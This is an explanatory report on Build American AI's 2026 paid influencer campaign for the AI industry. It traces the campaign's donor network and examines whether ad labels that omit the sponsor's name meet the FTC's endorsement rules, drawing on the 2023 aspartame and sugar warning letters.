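# Sponsorship disclosure in Build American AI's paid influencer videos

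## Who is Build American AI, and what did it pay creators to say?

Build American AI is a US advocacy group that promotes the AI industry's policy agenda, above all a single set of federal AI rules in place of separate state laws. In spring 2026 it paid lifestyle creators, who post about parenting, homes and daily routines on Instagram and TikTok, to praise American AI. It then offered other creators money to warn about China. Taylor Lorenz reported the campaign in Wired on 1 May 2026. She described posts by two mothers who had marked them as advertisements but had not said who paid for them.

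"Disclosure" can refer to an ad label or to sponsor identification. An ad label is any wording or tag that tells viewers a post is paid for, such as "ad", "#ad" or "sponsored". Sponsor identification means naming the person or organisation that paid. A post can carry an ad label without naming its sponsor, and critics of the campaign sometimes conflated the two. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press statement from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, complains of "undisclosed influencer ads". But the Wired passages it reproduces say that both women labelled their posts as ads, although the posts didn't name the sponsor. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation of separate and apparently paid campaigns on X, found one post whose author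 both marked it as an ad and mentioned Build American AI.

### A nonprofit attached to a super PAC

Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political spending network that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that October that Leading the Future would put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm races, while Build American AI would spend at least $10 million by spring on advertisements about policy.

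Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. Build American AI is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code and need not make its donors public. Political spending by such groups is called dark money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the midterms.

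The industry's opponents on regulation also pair a nonprofit with super PACs. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that wants stronger AI safeguards, is tied to three super PACs. Public First Action's only known donor is the AI company Anthropic, which announced its gift voluntarily.

Paying creators was a small part of what Build American AI did. With Leading the Future, it ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI rules. Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI, reported in *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* that the group had also spent $500,000 to $600,000 on Google and Meta ads, which collected sign-ups for a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Those ads were already asking people to help the US industry "beat China". The group softened its position on state laws in late May, when it backed an Illinois AI safety bill,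 although Gizmodo reported that it objected to the bill's requirement for outside audits. By the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), it had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

### Who funds Leading the Future

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, two political operatives, run Leading the Future. It passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Another super PAC, Building the Future, joined the network late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in writer Molly White's spending tracker, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) show that few donors fund the network. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, identified the contributor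 to American Mission.

| Donor on record | Amount | Recipient | Tie to a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million | Leading the Future | Co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) |
| Ben Horowitz | $25 million | Leading the Future | Co-founder of a16z |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future | President of OpenAI |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future | Married to Greg Brockman |
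| Ronald Conway | $500,000 | Think Big | Founder of the investment firm SV Angel |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | American Mission | Shares the name of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | Leading the Future | The AI company itself |

The money from the two largest donors, Andreessen and Horowitz, can be counted as either personal or corporate. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for January to March, records a $25 million payment from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, which the committee attributed half to Andreessen and half to Horowitz. News reports generally describe the money as theirs. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* instead classes $50.1 million of Leading the Future's money as corporate, which equals the combined gifts of the a16z founders and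 Perplexity. That total appears not to include the Brockmans' $25 million.

After the midterms, Citation Needed put the network's receipts at $80.8 million. That figure seems to count $5 million twice. It includes $5.5 million for Think Big, but Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that all but about $500,000 of that committee's money came from Leading the Future. The gifts in the table add up to roughly $76 million. Citation Needed also counts $37.6 million spent for or against candidates in 50 races. The largest item was $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June.

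The network then pulled back. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs were avoiding contested races as public anger over data centres and jobs grew. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent about $10 million on the general election and had just over $20 million left. Citation Needed lists a balance of zero, which seems inconsistent with its own totals.

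### Who funds Build American AI

Very little of the nonprofit's money can be traced through the super PAC's filings. Transformer found in FEC data that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. NOTUS's wording suggests $5 million, but the super PAC spent only about $11 million that year and sent $10 million of it to Think Big and American Mission, so the smaller figure must be right. In the first half of 2026, it sent those two committees another $30 million and a Florida affiliate $3 million. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), it still held $31.5 million at the end of June. Together, these sums account for nearly everything it had raised.

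Yet two months later Build American AI had about $50 million in the bank. Most of that must have come from donors who gave directly to the nonprofit rather than through the super PAC, and no public filing names them. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million. That is some $64 million more than the super PACs' named donors gave, which also suggests unnamed donors, though pledges may explain part of the gap. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give a further $25 million.

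Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI is among the unnamed donors. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto rather than him. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported both these messages and the denials. A spokesperson for Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliate, including nonprofits, had ever received funding from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. Brockman had already said on 28 May that the super PAC money was his and his wife's. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, added that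 the company had not given to any super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future.

The filings support OpenAI's denial for the super PACs, since the Brockmans gave in their own names and the company is not listed as a donor. For Build American AI there is no filing to check, so the denial rests on OpenAI's word. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president, but he ran the organisation. OpenAI also accepts that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, gave advice when the super PAC was starting up.

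The evidence of funding from Palantir, the data analysis company, is weaker. The Tech Oversight Project calls the network Palantir-funded in its headline, but no disclosed gift is in Palantir's name. The connection is Lonsdale, whom the Texas Tribune (2026) lists among Leading the Future's backers, and the $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises.

### From the donor to the viewer

Donors funded Build American AI directly or through Leading the Future. Build American AI used SM4, an influencer marketing agency, to run the video campaign. SM4 approached creators with an offer and talking points. Those who accepted made a video and posted it to their own followers, who saw only the creator, not the groups behind the campaign.

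The super PAC may have controlled the campaign even though the nonprofit paid for it. According to Transformer, Lorenz reported that the agency said it answered directly to Vlasto, who leads the super PAC and not the nonprofit. If a creator had written "paid for by Build American AI", her followers would have learned which organisation was paying, and a search would have led them to Leading the Future and its reported donors, but they still could not have found out who gave the nonprofit most of its $50 million.

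The campaign came to light because SM4 invited Lorenz to take part. Several other creators who had received similar invitations then confirmed the details to her.

### Praise for American AI, then warnings about China

The first phase was mild. In early April Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, posted an Instagram video about how AI helps her stay organised, saying in the voice-over that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Around the same time Uche Madson, a Virginia creator with 412,000 Instagram followers, told them that investing in American AI would bring innovation and jobs. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, a summary of the Wired article, describes another creator speaking outdoors in front of an American flag. Each creator made the political point, that the United States should lead in AI,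 within the sort of domestic material their followers were used to.

The second phase focused on China. Creators received offers such as $5,000 for one TikTok video, and an SM4 employee said the client wanted them to explain "why beating China is so important". In sample lines supplied by Build American AI, the speaker says she has "just learned" that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI. She worries that China could then get her and her children's personal data and take American jobs, and she ends with "In the AI innovation race, I’m Team USA!!!" In the suggested scripts, creators say such things while cooking or looking after children.

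The sample lines present a client's message as something a mother has recently learned for herself, so it matters whether her followers know that someone paid for it, and who. The lines name no product, candidate or bill, and they do not mention the federal law Build American AI had been campaigning for, which would override state AI rules. The Wired passages that the Tech Oversight Project reproduced describe offers and scripts for this phase, but no finished videos. Some creators turned the work down because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to put politics into lifestyle posts.

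In a briefing document for creators, Build American AI described the first group as "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" accounts. It now wanted to reach the followers of left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. These audiences had little obvious reason to trust a group funded through a network of venture capitalists and technology executives, half of whose election spending went to support Republicans.

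## What did the paid posts tell viewers about the payment?

According to Lorenz, Megan Linke and Uche Madson told their Instagram followers that their videos were advertisements but did not name the advertiser. A third creator, Melissa Strahle, posted a similar video, but how she marked it is less clear.

| Creator | Date (2026) | Platform | Followers reported | Message | Ad label? | Named Build American AI? |
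|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa Strahle | 1 April | Instagram | — | AI helps in daily life, and the US should keep leading | Unclear | Unclear |
| Megan Linke | Early April | Instagram | — | AI helps her stay organised, and the US should keep building it | Yes | No |
| Uche Madson | Around early April | Instagram | 412,000 | Investing in American AI will bring innovation and jobs | Yes | No |

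AI Directory, a site that lists AI tools and summarises news, gives a date for Strahle's video and mentions the American flag behind her. She is almost certainly the unnamed creator with a flag in IBTimes UK's article, which reports only that some of the early posts carried ad labels and that the source of the money "was not always made clear". Strahle may well have done the same as Linke and Madson, but that is a guess.

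Without the sponsor's name, followers had to guess who had paid. Creators who praise a tool in an ad are usually selling that tool, so a viewer who noticed the label on Linke's video could easily have concluded, wrongly, that an app maker had paid her. Madson's talk of investment and jobs was more obviously political, but a chip company or a trade association could as easily have paid for it as a group that wants to override state AI laws.

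It is also unclear how visible the labels were. Instagram cuts off long captions until the viewer taps to read more, so viewers are more likely to miss an "#ad" at the end of a caption than a spoken line at the start of a video. Instagram's own paid partnership label appears next to the account name and can name the partner. Neither post named a sponsor, so Linke and Madson must have either written their own labels or used Instagram's without naming a partner.

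Three creators' posts can't show how the whole campaign handled disclosure. There is no public list of the people SM4 paid, and labelled posts are the easiest for reporters to find. If other creators were paid but didn't label their videos, those videos would look like ordinary opinion and be much harder to trace. The known posts could make the campaign look more open about payment than it was.

Even less is known about the China phase. The three named creators all belong to the earlier phase, and it is unclear which warnings about China other creators published or how they labeled those posts.

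### Instructions and responses

The Wired passages that the Tech Oversight Project reproduced quote Build American AI's sample lines and its description of the creators it wanted next, but mention no instruction about labels. Build American AI or SM4 may have asked creators to write "ad" and leave out the client, or may have left both choices to them. Linke and Madson both left out the client's name, which could mean they had the same instructions. But an experienced creator might also add an ad label out of habit and not name the client because nobody asked her to.

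The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on another paid political campaign, in which Katie Porter, a former congresswoman who ran for governor of California, paid 12 influencers a total of $139,500. Avery Cyrus, a lifestyle creator with 9.5 million TikTok followers, received $25,000 for what appeared to be a single post, which disappeared after reporters asked about it. California law requires disclosure on paid political posts, but Eric Bogard, who runs Cyrus's agency, said that it "was not asked to oversee disclosure compliance" and had received no instructions about required disclosures. SM4 had a more direct role than Cyrus's agency and would have been the natural channel for any instructions about labels.

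Neither Build American AI nor SM4 appears to have explained publicly why the posts did not name a sponsor. Linke and Madson did not respond to Wired. The Tech Oversight Project complained that a Republican operative had handled Lorenz's request for comment about the left-leaning content for the campaign, but it did not repeat what the operative said. Two days after the Wired report, Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, spoke to Transformer about the group's funders, but not about how creators labelled their posts.

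### Were these "undisclosed influencer ads"?

The Tech Oversight Project is right that Linke's and Madson's posts didn't disclose who funded them, but calling them undisclosed ads is misleading. In influencer marketing, that term usually means posts that hide the fact that they are ads, which these posts didn't do. Someone who read only that phrase would think the two women had passed off paid posts as unpaid opinion. In the same press statement, the group also complains that "the funding behind the advertisements was not disclosed", and Sacha Haworth, its executive director, objects to "sketchy ads without disclosing the source".

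IBTimes UK is similarly imprecise. Its headline calls the campaign secret, and its article cites an academic's warning that people may mistake hidden advertising for independent content. That danger is greatest when a post has no label. Linke's and Madson's posts had labels, so followers who noticed them could at least learn that someone had paid for the videos.

Lorenz made a narrower criticism. She wrote that many influencers do not always disclose who funds their work, so many people scrolling through their feeds probably don't know they are taking in political messages from corporate interests. A label that only marks a post as an ad does not tell viewers who funded it.

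### Unlabelled posts on X

The word "undisclosed" better fits a set of posts on X that Model Republic investigated in November 2026, because most of them gave no sign that anyone had paid for them. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, found that more than 80 influencers had "likely been paid" over more than a year to share links to articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. He counted at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, each promoting a different web address, the latest of which ended on 10 November.

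Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that is critical of the AI industry and had already investigated the super PAC Leading the Future. According to the Tech Oversight Project, that investigation tied the super PAC to a fake news site that used AI bots posing as reporters. The group's stance is a reason to check the work on X carefully, and Model Republic has published the underlying data.

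Dowdell examined the links in the posts. A typical post had a shortened bit.ly link that redirected almost instantly through a second address, mycreator.studio, before opening the article. The second address included a code for the creator and the campaign. Websites routinely track clicks, but here an intermediary tracked them, rather than the site the reader ended up on. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with links that took this route, most of them on subjects other than AI. Some of the creators also shared such links on Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Truth Social.

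He traced mycreator.studio to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm whose creators once included Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now the director of the FBI. Wired reported in 2022 that Urban Legend used another domain, exc.to. Links from that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021, and one creator who used such links confirmed to Wired having a contract with the firm. Many of the newer links also led to pages whose web addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and no address listed a different source without also listing "urban_legend".

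The evidence of payment comes mainly from Urban Legend's terms. An archived copy of its web app from December 2023 includes an agreement to pay creators for "conversions", which can be clicks, sign-ups or donations. Kaya Jones, who shared more than a hundred of the tracked links, also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to the firm's website. Urban Legend declined to comment.

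This is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns and good evidence that it paid the creators. Any single post was likely paid, but not certainly. A creator whose link produced no conversions might have earned nothing, and someone who copied a link from another person's post would have spread the same tracking code for free. The firm may also have changed its terms since 2023.

The links are much weaker evidence of who hired Urban Legend, because they lead only to the promoted article. Some campaigns promoted Nvidia's letter on open-weights AI, an interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, or the sale of the company's H200 chips to China. Others promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark money group with ties to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. But a company can benefit from an article without paying to promote it, and a publisher may buy traffic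 for its own reasons.

Someone may have paid for the articles too. Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Lyceum launched in June 2026, and every unsigned policy editorial from its first two months was tied to an Urban Legend campaign. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, ran an unsigned article praising Nvidia's chip sales to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours. The timing suggests coordination but doesn't show who the buyer was. None of the three sites responded to Model Republic.

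Other outlets were less careful about the remaining doubt over whether the influencers were paid. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) includes the word "allegedly" in its summary but not in its headline. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) also presents payment as fact in its headline. According to its summary, more than 80 influencers, with a reach of 14 million followers, pushed chip exports to China. Model Republic's figure of 80 covers all the AI-related campaigns, including attacks on AI companies and on regulation, so the number who promoted chip sales was probably smaller.

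Urban Legend probably ran these campaigns for several clients with conflicting aims, and Build American AI was probably not behind all of them. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", though OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors. The defence of chip sales to China is hard to reconcile with Build American AI's message about beating China, and three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI or pro-safety.

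Viewers of the one X post that carried an ad label and mentioned Build American AI had a name to look up, unlike Linke's and Madson's followers. But the mention did not necessarily tell them that the group had paid. The post also suggests that Build American AI had no blanket rule against creators using its name in ads. It is unclear whether the group asked for the disclosure or the creator volunteered it.

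## Would an ad label without a sponsor's name satisfy the FTC's endorsement rules?

An ad label without a sponsor's name would usually be enough for an ordinary product advertisement, but probably not for videos like Megan Linke's and Uche Madson's. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the ban on deceptive advertising, generally accepts a plain "#ad" when viewers can tell whose product a creator is praising. But in 2023 its staff objected to posts that defended aspartame and sugar under similar labels without making clear that trade groups had apparently paid for them. The rules apply to Linke's and Madson's videos only if the FTC has authority over paid messages about AI policy, which is a separate question.

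The rules come from the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), or Endorsement Guides. In them, the FTC explains how it applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, when someone endorses a product. Section 5 is binding law, but the Guides are not. In its 2023 notice adopting the current text, the FTC replied to a critic that the Guides "are not regulations" and that any enforcement action would have to establish a violation of Section 5 itself. A creator who departs from the Guides does not break the law by that fact alone, but the FTC has announced that it may treat such conduct as deceptive.

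FTC staff also publish answers to common questions, with more specific advice on wording and placement. That advice has less authority than the Guides, and staff warn that following it does not guarantee protection from liability.

Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, a post needs a clear and conspicuous disclosure if it is an endorsement, the endorser has a material connection to the advertiser, and a significant minority of the audience would not expect that connection.

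### Endorsement, payment and expectation

The FTC's Endorsement Guides define an endorsement as a promotional message for a product that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. Scripted praise can qualify. In one of the Guides' examples, an actor's scripted praise for a home exercise machine is an endorsement because viewers will probably think he means it. But an unfamiliar announcer who only speaks for a drug company is not endorsing its product. Linke and Madson are much closer to the actor, since their followers know them and heard them give what sounded like their own opinions. The Guides also define "product" broadly enough to include a whole industry, so praise for American AI could qualify even if the creator mentioned no particular app.

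The later warnings about China fit the definition of an endorsement less well. Under the Guides, a paid attack on a competitor is not an endorsement, although it can still be deceptive under Section 5. A video that only warned about Chinese AI might therefore fall outside the Guides. But Build American AI's sample lines end with the speaker declaring herself for "Team USA", which promotes one side as well as criticising the other. FTC staff also advise creators to disclose a deal with a brand when they criticise that brand's competitors.

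Those sample lines raise another problem, because an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. FTC staff see nothing inherently wrong with several influencers posting the same prepared text, as long as each is truthful. But a mother who recited a worry about China getting her children's data, and did not have that worry, would mislead her followers even if she prominently marked the video as an ad.

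A material connection is a tie between the endorser and the advertiser, most obviously payment, that could change how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. The creator does not have to reveal the amount, and FTC staff accept the word "paid" whether she received $100 or $1,000. It is unclear what Linke and Madson earned, but a fee anywhere near the $5,000 that SM4 later offered for one video would be material. The Guides refer to a connection with the "seller" of the product, which is slightly awkward here because Build American AI does not sell anything. FTC staff did not treat that as an obstacle in 2023, when they wrote to trade associations whose members sold the products.

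Endorsers need not disclose a payment that viewers already expect, such as a film star's fee for a television commercial. The FTC first proposed to excuse disclosure when all but "an insignificant portion" of the audience understood the connection. The final text required disclosure when "a significant minority" did not understand it. The FTC gave no percentage and said that the question might need empirical testing.

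Whether an endorser should disclose a connection can depend on the setting. The Guides describe a physician who praises an anti-snoring product. In a television ad, viewers would expect the company to have paid him a reasonable amount for appearing. On social media, they might think he is giving an independent professional opinion, so he should disclose the connection. Linke's video was about family organisation and appeared on an account about family life. Without a label, many followers could easily have taken it as unpaid advice.

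Some followers presumably know that lifestyle creators take sponsorships, but they can't tell from that which videos are sponsored. The FTC made a similar point about video games, writing that many players know reviewers get games early but may not know whether a particular reviewer received only early access or a large payment as well. Madson's followers could have expected her to advertise household products without expecting her to work for a group attached to a super PAC. Nobody appears to have asked them, so evidence of what they expected is missing, though the test requires only that a significant minority did not expect the connection.

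### Where the label has to appear

The FTC's 2023 revision added a definition of "clear and conspicuous" that requires a disclosure to be "difficult to miss" and "easily understandable by ordinary consumers". The disclosure should be visible if the creator makes her claim in pictures, audible if she makes it aloud, and both if she does both. On social media, it should also be "unavoidable".

Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, a creator can't rely on a notice on her profile page, because people who see the post may never visit the profile. She also can't put the disclosure in the part of a caption that appears only after a tap on "more" if the endorsement is visible without tapping. The FTC based that example on its case against the company Teami. A platform's built-in disclosure tool may also be inadequate. The Guides describe one that displays small white text on a pale background, next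 to unrelated words, in a post that lasts five seconds.

FTC staff consider a disclosure in TikTok's text description "very unlikely to be clear and conspicuous", because the print is small and the video distracts from it. On Instagram, they want any caption label to appear in the two or three lines visible without a tap. They recommend large text over the video, preferably with a spoken disclosure, and they prefer disclosures at the beginning rather than the end because some people stop watching. Anyone watching with the sound off would miss a disclosure that is only spoken.

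Linke made her point about building AI in the United States in a voice-over, so under the Guides she should have disclosed the payment aloud, and also on screen if the visuals conveyed the message too. Wired reports only that she and Madson marked their posts as ads. A spoken "this is an ad" with matching large text at the start of each video would probably have been prominent enough, but "#ad" at the end of a long caption would not have been. Instagram's paid partnership label would have been doubtful on its own. Either woman could therefore have failed the FTC's standard for reasons unrelated to omitting the sponsor's name.

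### When "#ad" is enough

The FTC's Endorsement Guides do not expressly require every endorser to name the sponsor. Under section 255.5, a disclosure can omit the "complete details" of the connection, but it must convey what kind of connection it is "sufficiently for consumers to evaluate its significance". How much detail the disclosure needs depends on what viewers can already work out.

FTC staff think that "#ad" or "Ad:" at the start of a post would likely be effective. They also say that "Sponsored by XYZ" is clearer than "Sponsored" when XYZ is a brand name. A label without a name works in most product ads because the brand appears elsewhere in the post. If a creator holds up a bottle of shampoo, praises the brand and writes "#ad", her followers can safely assume that the shampoo company paid her.

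Other staff answers cover posts where followers can't make that assumption. Staff say a person who writes about a nightclub after getting free tickets should not say only "I received free tickets", because readers might think they came from a friend or a radio station. The word "gifted" is similarly ambiguous without a brand's name. Staff advise that "#ad" might be fine for an influencer on a sponsored trip but could sometimes be confusing, and that the influencer should probably name the sponsor if its identity "is unclear but would matter to consumers".

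"Probably" leaves some room for argument, but *Is Ad Still Enough*, a commentary by the advertising lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit, turns the advice into a firmer rule. It says each post should identify the sponsor when the sponsor is unclear but material to consumers, and suggests a conspicuous hashtag containing the sponsor's name. FTC staff also expect each post to include its own disclosure, because viewers may not have seen the others.

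### The letters about aspartame and sugar

Fourteen warning letters that FTC staff sent in November 2023 are the best guide to how they would treat an unnamed sponsor. According to the FTC's announcement, staff wrote to the American Beverage Association and ten dietitians and other health influencers about posts on aspartame, an artificial sweetener. They also wrote to the Canadian Sugar Institute and two dietitians about posts that encouraged people to eat foods containing sugar. In each case, the trade group had apparently paid for the posts.

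| Influencer | Apparent sponsor | Message | Labels | Objection to the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephanie Grasso | American Beverage Association | Aspartame is safe, and health advice against it is weak | "#ad" and "Paid partnership" | No sponsor named |
| Idrees Mughal | American Beverage Association | Aspartame does not cause cancer | "#ad" and "Paid partnership", with "ameribev" named on Instagram | Many viewers may not know what "ameribev" is |
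| Leslie Bonci | American Beverage Association | Up to 75 packets of aspartame a day are safe | "#client" | Ambiguous |
| Jenn Messina | Canadian Sugar Institute | Foods containing sugar are fine to eat | "#sponsored" and, on most posts by the two dietitians, "Paid partnership with @cndnsugarnutr" | Viewers are unlikely to recognise the account name |
| Lindsay Pleskot | Canadian Sugar Institute | Foods containing sugar are fine to eat | "AD" and, on most posts by the two dietitians, "Paid partnership with @cndnsugarnutr" | Viewers are unlikely to recognise the account name |

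Grasso's case is the closest to Linke's and Madson's. In a July 2023 video on Instagram and TikTok, she asked why anyone would discourage people from using sweeteners that were "considered safe" and called the World Health Organization's recommendation "clickbait based on low quality science". The FTC (2023) raised four concerns in a letter to her. The video itself contained no disclosure. The "#ad" was in the sixth or seventh line of the caption, where most viewers would have to tap to see it. Viewers could too easily miss the "Paid partnership" label. Finally, even viewers who read both labels might not have learned enough, because neither identified the sponsor.

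Staff explained that without the sponsor's name, viewers might not realise that the sponsor was promoting the sale of aspartame or products containing it, and might not be able to judge how much weight to give Grasso's endorsement. This concern is separate from the ones about visibility, so moving "#ad" to the top of the caption or having Grasso say it aloud would not have resolved it.

In one video, Mughal said the risky daily amount of aspartame for a small adult was as many as 36 cans of Diet Coke. He did name a partner on Instagram, with the label "Paid partnership with ameribev", but the FTC (2023) told him that even this might be inadequate because many viewers may not understand the abbreviation. FTC staff made the same complaint to the association itself. MediaPost's *FTC Warns Influencers, Trade Groups Over Aspartame Ads* takes their letter to mean that the influencers should have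 used the sponsor's full name.

The FTC applied the same reasoning in its letter to the sugar institute. Messina and Pleskot had used the paid partnership tool with the institute's account name, but the FTC (2023) thought consumers were unlikely to know that "cndnsugarnutr" meant the Canadian Sugar Institute, so a name helps only if viewers can recognise it. In Bonci's case the FTC (2023) objected only to "#client", which it called "ambiguous and inadequate". The tag does not show who is whose client or make clear that someone paid for the post.

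According to the Associated Press (2023), the American Beverage Association defended the posts by saying that nobody had questioned their substance and that it would continue to disclose its relationship with dietitians. The first point is fair, but the letters were about disclosure, and an accurate statement about aspartame can still mislead viewers about who is behind it.

An official in the FTC's advertising division signed these letters, which are not rulings, to "express concerns" that the posts "may be deceptive or unfair". The official asked each recipient to reply within 15 working days with the steps they were taking. The passages about unnamed sponsors repeatedly use "may" and "might". Some later summaries are less cautious. The law firm Finnegan says the letters set out what an adequate disclosure "requires". But Jennifer Santos, an attorney at the advertising industry's self-regulatory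 National Advertising Division, keeps to the staff's wording that labels such as "#ad" "may not adequately identify the sponsor".

FTC staff warned the letters' recipients of civil penalties of up to $50,120 per violation, but only for future conduct. They enclosed a notice with each letter listing practices that the FTC had already found unlawful in litigated cases. Someone who receives such a notice and then engages in one of those practices can face those penalties. The notice lists failing to disclose a material connection, but it does not mention disclosing a payment while leaving out the payer's name. A creator who wrote "#ad" could argue that she had disclosed the connection and that the older cases did not require more. It is also unclear whether Build American AI, SM4 or any of their creators ever received a notice.

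Warning letters remain a normal first step for the FTC. In December 2025 it sent them to ten companies over suspected breaches of its Consumer Review Rule, which, unlike the Guides, is a binding regulation. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) notes that such letters can lead to formal investigations if recipients do not fix the problem. The 2023 letters are good evidence of what would worry FTC staff, but much weaker evidence of what a court would decide.

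### Linke's and Madson's missing sponsor

By the standard in those letters, the April 2026 posts have the same weakness as Grasso's. In both cases, a creator with a personal following argued a contested point and marked the post as an ad, but did not name the interested group behind it. Linke's followers had less to help them guess the sponsor. Viewers of a paid video defending aspartame might well suspect the soft drinks industry, but the label on Linke's video suggested an app maker, if anyone.

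This wrong guess would affect which parts of the video a follower doubted. She might discount Linke's praise for AI as an organising tool but treat the remark about building it in the United States as Linke's own aside, even though that remark was the part closest to Build American AI's agenda. An example in the Guides shows how a partial disclosure can mislead in this way. A reviewer says that a developer gave her a 99-cent app for free but does not mention that it also paid her $50. Her disclosure is true, but it suggests that she received nothing else.

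There is a reasonable case that "#ad" alone is enough. Viewers who see it learn the most important fact, that someone paid for the message, and the Guides do not require every detail. The aspartame and sugar posts also involved health, and most of their creators were dietitians. When the FTC announced the letters, Samuel Levine, then head of its consumer protection bureau, said disclosure was especially important for health and safety claims from people whose advice the public relies on. Linke claimed no such expertise. The staff's explanation to Grasso was also partly about a hidden interest in selling a product, whereas Build American AI's immediate interest was in policy.

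These differences would make the FTC less likely to act, but they don't address the staff's central point about weight and credibility. A follower who learned that an AI industry group had paid for Madson's video might reasonably reconsider her claim that investing in American AI would bring jobs. If the Guides apply, FTC staff would probably find an ad label without a sponsor's name inadequate on both posts. To prove deception under Section 5, the agency would need the full posts and perhaps evidence of who followers thought was paying.

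### Would the name "Build American AI" be enough?

The name "Build American AI" is at least in ordinary words, so it is clearer than "ameribev" or "cndnsugarnutr". "Build American AI paid me to make this video" would closely match one of the forms that FTC staff recommend. It would tell viewers that an organisation with an interest in promoting American AI had paid for the video, and they could look the organisation up.

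The name "Build American AI" would not tell viewers that AI investors and executives are behind the group's network. The American Beverage Association's full name indicates an industry group, but "Build American AI" could be a government programme, a charity that trains workers or a campaign to buy American products. The FTC considers how a disclosure looks to the audience an ad targets, which here would be the followers of left-leaning lifestyle creators. Few of them are likely to have heard of the group.

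FTC staff's published answers include an example of a misleadingly neutral sponsor name. A YouTube network called XYZ takes money from a video game company and pays its members to review the company's games. The reviewers plan to say that their videos are "sponsored by XYZ". FTC staff reject this because many viewers could think XYZ was a neutral third party and would not realise that the game company had paid. A critic could say the same of Build American AI, because naming it on screen would not identify its donors.

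The comparison with XYZ is limited because XYZ was passing on a client's money to promote that client's games, while Build American AI was campaigning for its own declared agenda. The Guides do not require an advocacy group to list its donors in an ad, and the 2023 letters did not ask the beverage association to name its member companies. The case for disclosing more would be stronger if Leading the Future, rather than the nonprofit, had directed the campaign. SM4's reported claim that it answered to the super PAC's Josh Vlasto suggests that Leading the Future did.

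Naming Build American AI as the payer would probably have satisfied FTC staff, but "Paid for by Build American AI, an AI industry advocacy group" would have been much safer because it also tells viewers what the payer wanted. Merely mentioning the group would be weaker. Staff do not accept a brand tag as a disclosure, since people often tag brands they simply like. The one X post that Model Republic found with both an ad label and a mention of Build American AI came closer to adequate disclosure than Linke's or Madson's, but the mention may have had the same weakness as a brand tag.

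### Who would be responsible

Under the Guides, everyone in the chain from advertiser to endorser could be responsible. An advertiser may be liable if its endorsers do not disclose their connection to it. It should tell them what to disclose, monitor what they post and correct failures. Doing so in good faith reduces the risk of enforcement but does not eliminate it. During the 2023 revision, the FTC disagreed with a commenter who argued that an advertiser should be liable only if it had a contract with the endorser and had either neglected its oversight or asked for a false claim.

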